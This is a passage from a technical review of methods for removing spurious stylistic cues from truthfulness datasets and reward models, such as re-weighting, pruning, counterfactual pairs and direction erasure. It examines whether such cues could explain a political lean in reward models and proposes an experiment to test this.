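Schuster and colleagues, who found that phrases such as "did not" mark false claims in FEVER, also tried to cancel those cues. They kept every claim but made some count more than others in training. For each phrase $j$ and label $c$, they calculated what share of the phrase's weighted occurrences has that label:

$$b_j^c=\frac{\sum_{i\,\ni\, j,\; y_i=c}(1+\alpha_i)}{\sum_{i\,\ni\, j}(1+\alpha_i)}$$

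The sums run over the claims $i$ that contain the phrase, $y_i$ is the claim's label, and $\alpha_i$ is its extra weight. The team then looked for extra weights that would make each phrase's largest share as small as possible, with a penalty for large weights. FEVER has three labels, so the ideal share is one third.

Suppose 100 claims contain "did not" and 83 of them are refuted. To bring the refuted share down to a third, each of the other 17 claims has to count almost ten times as much as a refuted one, so a few claims have a lot of influence. In FEVER, re-weighting lowered the refuted share for "did not" from 83 to 35 percent and for "failed to" from 88 to 33 percent.

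The benefit was small. On the pairs written so that the label can't be predicted from the claim alone, BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3 to 61.6 percent, while on ordinary claims it fell from 86.2 to 84.6 percent. An older network gained 3.4 points on these pairs and lost 4.8 on ordinary claims. BERT's gap between the two tests narrowed only from 28 points to 23, although the best-known phrases no longer predicted the label. Combinations of weaker cues may have remained. Many of these pairs also contradict real facts, so BERT's knowledge of those facts could have caused errors.

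Namjoo and colleagues delete pairs instead. Their method, Audit-Prune, fits the six-feature classifier to TruthfulQA and gives each pair of answers a score for how strongly it supports the classifier's cues:

$$b_i=\sum_{f}|\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf 1\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f>0\}$$

Here $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight on feature $f$, $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the true answer's value minus the false answer's in pair $i$, in standard deviations, and $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average of that difference over the dataset. The last factor is 1 if the pair's difference has the same sign as the average, and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, the classifier's weights are 0.6 for negation and 0.1 for length, and true answers usually have more of both. A pair whose true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negation but is shorter than the false one scores 0.6 × 1.5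 = 0.9. Length adds nothing because its difference in this pair has the opposite sign from the average.

The program deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53. It then restores any deleted pairs it can without pushing the AUC above the limit. It kept 476 of the 790 pairs, and the AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528. Without refitting, when the researchers scored all the pairs once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never went below 0.583, presumably because removing one cue changes which pairs carry the others.

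They also compared Audit-Prune with AFLite, an older method that deletes whatever a classifier finds easiest to predict from a language model's representation of the text. At the same size, AFLite left an AUC of 0.603. It is also less suitable for testing the stylistic hypothesis, because facts as well as style can make a pair easy to predict.

The researchers retrained their nine truth classifiers on the 476 pairs and tested them again on statements with the usual cues reversed. The table lists the five that improved significantly over training on the full set. Its middle column averages the results from ten random subsets of 476 pairs.

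| Classifier built on | All 790 pairs | Random 476 pairs | Cleaned 476 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |

On ordinary wording, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the nine. That is good evidence that the shortcut came from the data and that cleaning can weaken it. But Llama and BGE-large still scored below 50 percent, so some of the shortcut may remain, perhaps through cues that the six features do not cover.

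The six-feature classifier still got every reversed pair wrong after cleaning. Its weights must have shrunk, but accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so even tiny weights in the old direction produce the same mistakes. Political lean depends on the size of the weights, so it would be a more sensitive measure of the change.

### Adding pairs that cancel the cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the existing preference data and added new pairs to it. They took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as vagueness, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. The chosen answer stayed the same, so the new pair teaches the reward model that the feature does not make an answer better. After further training on such pairs, the models' preferences differed from those of the majority of human raters 32.5 percent of the time, down from 39.4 percent. The models'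 RewardBench scores hardly changed.

The change in disagreement varied widely between cues. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. Before the extra training, the models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so there was little or nothing to correct.

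The design makes this kind of error likely because the feature is always in the losing answer, so the added pairs push its weight below zero instead of towards zero. Truthfulness data allow a more balanced version, because negating a simple statement reverses its truth value. In one pair, "Paris is the capital of France" could be preferred to "Paris is not the capital of France". In a second pair, "Lyon is not the capital of France" could be preferred to "Lyon is the capital of France". The word "not" would then appear in one true statement and one false statement.

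All of these methods require someone to name the cue, which is a problem if the lean comes from something as hard to define as register. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid this by naming what should matter instead. A language model lists qualities such as accuracy and relevance, then writes versions of an answer that are better or worse in one of them. The team also takes pairs of answers, puts each pair under an unrelated question and labels it a tie, since neither answer is now any use. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

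$$\mathcal L_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers' scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points, so scoring one answer's style above the other's no longer reduces the loss. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, this training raised a single-score reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1 to 85.5 percent.

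The trick would need some changes for the 2024 experiment. Two of its four datasets use a prompt that asks only for a true statement, with or without a topic, and a true statement about rivers is still true when the topic is vitamins. Labelling matched political statements as ties would be easier and would almost certainly reduce the lean. But it would do so whatever had caused the lean, so it could remedy the lean but not show what caused it.

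### Erasing a direction from a finished model

Fein and colleagues remove a bias without any retraining. To find the direction for hedging, they feed a reward model the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and record the internal state that goes into the final layer. The direction $p$ is the average hedged state minus the average direct state, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from the internal state $h$ of every text the model scores:

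$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha=1$, nothing is left along $p$, so two texts that differ only in that direction get the same score.

After the edit, all five reward models scored the direct version of an answer above the hedged version when they had ranked the right answer first, and below it when they had not. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer general test, stayed at 70.1 percent. Removing a direction for length lowered accuracy on that test by 0.8 points. In the OpenAssistant model, it also cut the test's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07.

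For political lean, the effect of such an edit follows directly from the formula if the final layer is linear. Write $w$ for that layer's weights and $\bar h_L-\bar h_R$ for the difference between the average internal states of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Then

$$\text{lean}_{\text{new}}=\text{lean}-\alpha\,(w\cdot p)\,\big(p\cdot(\bar h_L-\bar h_R)\big)$$

If one unit along the hedging direction lowers the score by 0.8, and right-leaning statements are on average 0.2 units further along it than left-leaning ones, erasing the direction lowers the lean by (−0.8) × (−0.2) = 0.16. A researcher could run this calculation on existing reward models using only the internal states for the political statements.

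A direction for hedging may also contain information about truth, or about which side a statement supports, and erasing it would then reduce the lean for reasons unrelated to style. One check is to repeat the calculation on political statements without hedges, such as the published TwinViews samples, which seem to have none. If the lean still falls, hedging words can't be the reason. Another check is to test whether the edited model has become worse at telling true political claims from false ones.

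Some biases were resistant to the edit. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models scored it above the right answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases, even though they had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. No projection reduced this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss. Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models as resistant. The correlation between a text's reward and how typical the text was of a given language model had a magnitude of 0.2 to 0.4 and could be positive or negative.

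Political register is probably more like a language model's writing style than like a stock phrase at the start of a sentence. If so, erasing a single direction could leave the lean in place even if register caused it.

### Overcorrection

Removing too much of a bias creates the opposite one. The developers of several recent reward models curated their training data to stop the models favouring long answers. On maths questions, Fein and colleagues found that some of these models now score correct answers lower for being wordy, and so choose wrong ones more often. Their own method can also overshoot, because $\alpha=1$ erases a direction and $\alpha=1.5$ reverses it at half strength. They used the method to make stated confidence a better guide to whether a model had the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at $\alpha=1$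 but fell to 0.01 at $\alpha=1.5$. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even $\alpha=1$ was too much, and the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13.

RM-Bench is a test set that makes overcorrection easy to see. It has a short version, a long version and a long formatted version of each answer. The better answer is longer or more formatted in Easy comparisons, the worse answer is longer or more formatted in Hard comparisons, and both answers have the same style in Normal comparisons. A model that ignored style would do equally well on all three. The table shows accuracy before and after six corrections.

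| Correction | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed penalty per character | FsfairX | 88.4 → 82.4 | 75.7 → 77.1 | 49.8 → 59.6 |
| Subtract the part of the score that length predicts | FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 |
| Fix selected neurons at their median | FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 |
| Subtract the average formatting difference inside the network | Skywork | 88.9 → 20.8 | 74.9 → 54.0 | 47.3 → 81.5 |
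| Switch off ten formatting features | Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| Re-weight the training pairs and retrain | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

The FsfairX figures come from Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. Their own method finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, exclamation marks or three other features, and holds them at a typical value. It avoids overcorrection but barely corrects anything on this test. Removing the part of the score predicted from length overcorrects badly, turning a 39-point advantage for elaborate answers into a 20-point advantage for plain ones.

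*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both of the Skywork corrections. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain text at each layer lowered overall accuracy to 52 percent, close to chance, apparently because that difference also contains information about content. The paper's preferred method uses a sparse autoencoder and switches off only the ten features that respond most consistently to formatting. Across six reward models, this raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1.

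Most of the formatting features that Sun's team found are in the first few layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base of all six models, Tam's partisan probe became accurate only around layer 14. Switching off early features is therefore less likely to erase a political position directly, although later layers build on the early ones. If switching them off reduced the lean, that would be fairly strong evidence that simple surface cues contribute to it.

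Switching off features chosen for one reward model can make another less accurate. When the team took the features chosen for Skywork and switched them off in Tulu, Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9 to 54.2 percent and the overall average fell from 66.5 to 60.0.

A high score on hard comparisons alone can hide overcorrection. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate correction to the final layer for each of several features. For a new dataset, it applies the corrections that most affect the scores, without requiring labels for which answers are better. Across five reward models, this improved accuracy on three tests by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. But the tests consist mainly of pairs in which style favours the worse answer, so a model that had been overcorrected to penalise elaborate answers would also do well on them. However, the method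 limits each correction according to how much it lowers accuracy on ordinary pairs, which makes extreme overcorrection less likely.

### Side effects and substitute cues

The last row of the table comes from Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*. They estimate how much each of 74,508 training pairs contributes to a behaviour $\phi$ by sampling many slightly altered copies of the trained model:

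$$\chi_j=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\;\ell_j-L\big]$$

Here $\ell_j$ is a copy's loss on pair $j$ and $L$ is its average loss. $\chi_j$ is positive if the copies that fit pair $j$ unusually well also tend to show more of the behaviour. Giving such a pair more weight should strengthen the behaviour. The researchers chose weights that should make the model worse on Easy comparisons and better on Hard ones, then retrained it.

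Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, and the overall average barely changed. But on harmless requests that a chatbot should answer, accuracy on Easy comparisons fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. In those comparisons, the right answer is a full reply and the wrong one is typically a short refusal. The researchers traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. An average over all subjects would have hidden this problem, and an average lean over all political topics could hide a similar one.

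The method gave about 5 percent of the pairs negative weights, which the team handled by swapping the chosen and rejected answers. In a truthfulness dataset, that swap would train the model to prefer false statements. It would be safer to let $\phi$ be the political lean and just read the pairs with the highest $\chi_j$. A shared cue, such as "refused to" in the false claim, would support the stylistic hypothesis, while a shared subject, such as medicine, would count against it.

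Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. Suppose negation and sweeping wording always occur together in false statements, and a reward model gives each a weight of −0.4. If a developer breaks the link between negation and falsehood in the training data but leaves sweeping wording alone, retraining can move the whole −0.8 onto sweeping wording. If right-leaning statements contain more of both, the lean may not fall. Editing the finished model avoids this because the other weights don't change.

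Corrections for several features can also interfere with each other. Shinoda and colleagues corrected five features at once, including the number of paragraphs. Accuracy should have risen when the better answer had fewer paragraphs than the worse one, but it fell by about a point in both of their reward models. They suspect that the corrections interact.

### Adjusting political lean directly

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies that measures political lean. It replaces the usual reward model with a weighted sum of a language model's ratings on separate criteria. The experiments use 89 criteria from a list of 329 based on the published principles for Anthropic's Claude. Liberal and conservative argumentation are separate criteria. The researchers raised the weight on one and lowered the weight on the other by the same amount,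 then trained three language models on the highest-scoring answers. All three models moved in the intended direction, including on political topics left out of the training.

This experiment shows that a developer can shift a chatbot's lean by changing the reward, but it doesn't show what causes a lean in the first place. The weights apply to political arguments, not to a stylistic cue, and the training questions were political.

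The framework could still help with style. A developer can fix the sign of a criterion's weight in advance, so that the reward never encourages a behaviour such as flattery, even if the training labels favour it. In a factual reward model of this kind, the developer could set the weights for tone and hedging to zero. Style could still affect the reward if the language model that rates accuracy gives higher marks to a certain register.

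### Retraining on cleaned data

The most direct test would repeat the 2024 experiment with one change. One group of reward models would train on a cleaned truthfulness dataset, and another on random subsets of the uncleaned data of the same size. Both groups would score the same political statements. If the removed cue had contributed to the left lean, the lean should be smaller in the first group.

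The random subsets are essential because training on less data can change the result by itself. In the table of retrained classifiers, ModernBERT scored 12 points higher when trained on the cleaned data than on the full dataset, and 28 points higher than on random subsets. The subsets should also match the cleaned data in content. Audit-Prune removed 44 percent of TruthfulQA's adversarial questions, which were chosen because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, and 35 percent of the others. A purely random subset would therefore contain more adversarial questions than the cleaned data.

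Two checks are needed before comparing the models' political lean. The cleaned models should do better than the others on statements with reversed cues. If they don't, the cleaning has not worked, and an unchanged lean would not show whether the cue contributed to it. The cleaned models should also recognise ordinary true statements about as well as the others. Otherwise, their lean could shrink simply because they had learned less.

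If negation matters, FEVER and TruthfulQA should give opposite results, which few other explanations predict. By the earlier arithmetic, a model with no other information would give "did not" a weight of about −1.6 after training on FEVER and an opening negation about +1.65 after training on TruthfulQA. If the model applies these weights to any negation, and 5 percent of left-leaning statements contain one compared with 15 percent of right-leaning ones, negation adds 0.16 to the left lean on FEVER and subtracts about as much on TruthfulQA. Cleaning should therefore lower the left lean on FEVER and raise it on TruthfulQA.

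A third group could train on the pairs with the strongest cues, which Audit-Prune would delete first. With equal amounts of data in each group, the lean should change steadily from the cleaned group through the random group to this one, which would be more convincing than a single difference between two groups.

The experiment needs more runs than the five per combination used in 2024. If the lean varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, five runs per group give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18, which is larger than many plausible effects. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 63 runs per group. At the 2024 rate of 60 models in 20 hours, two groups of that size would take about 42 hours on one graphics card.

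Comparing retraining on cleaned data with editing the finished model could also show where a stylistic preference came from. Retraining on cleaned data removes only what the model learned from the truthfulness dataset, while erasing a direction in the finished model removes the preference whatever its source. If erasing the hedging direction lowered the lean and retraining did not, the preference for or against hedging probably came from pretraining.
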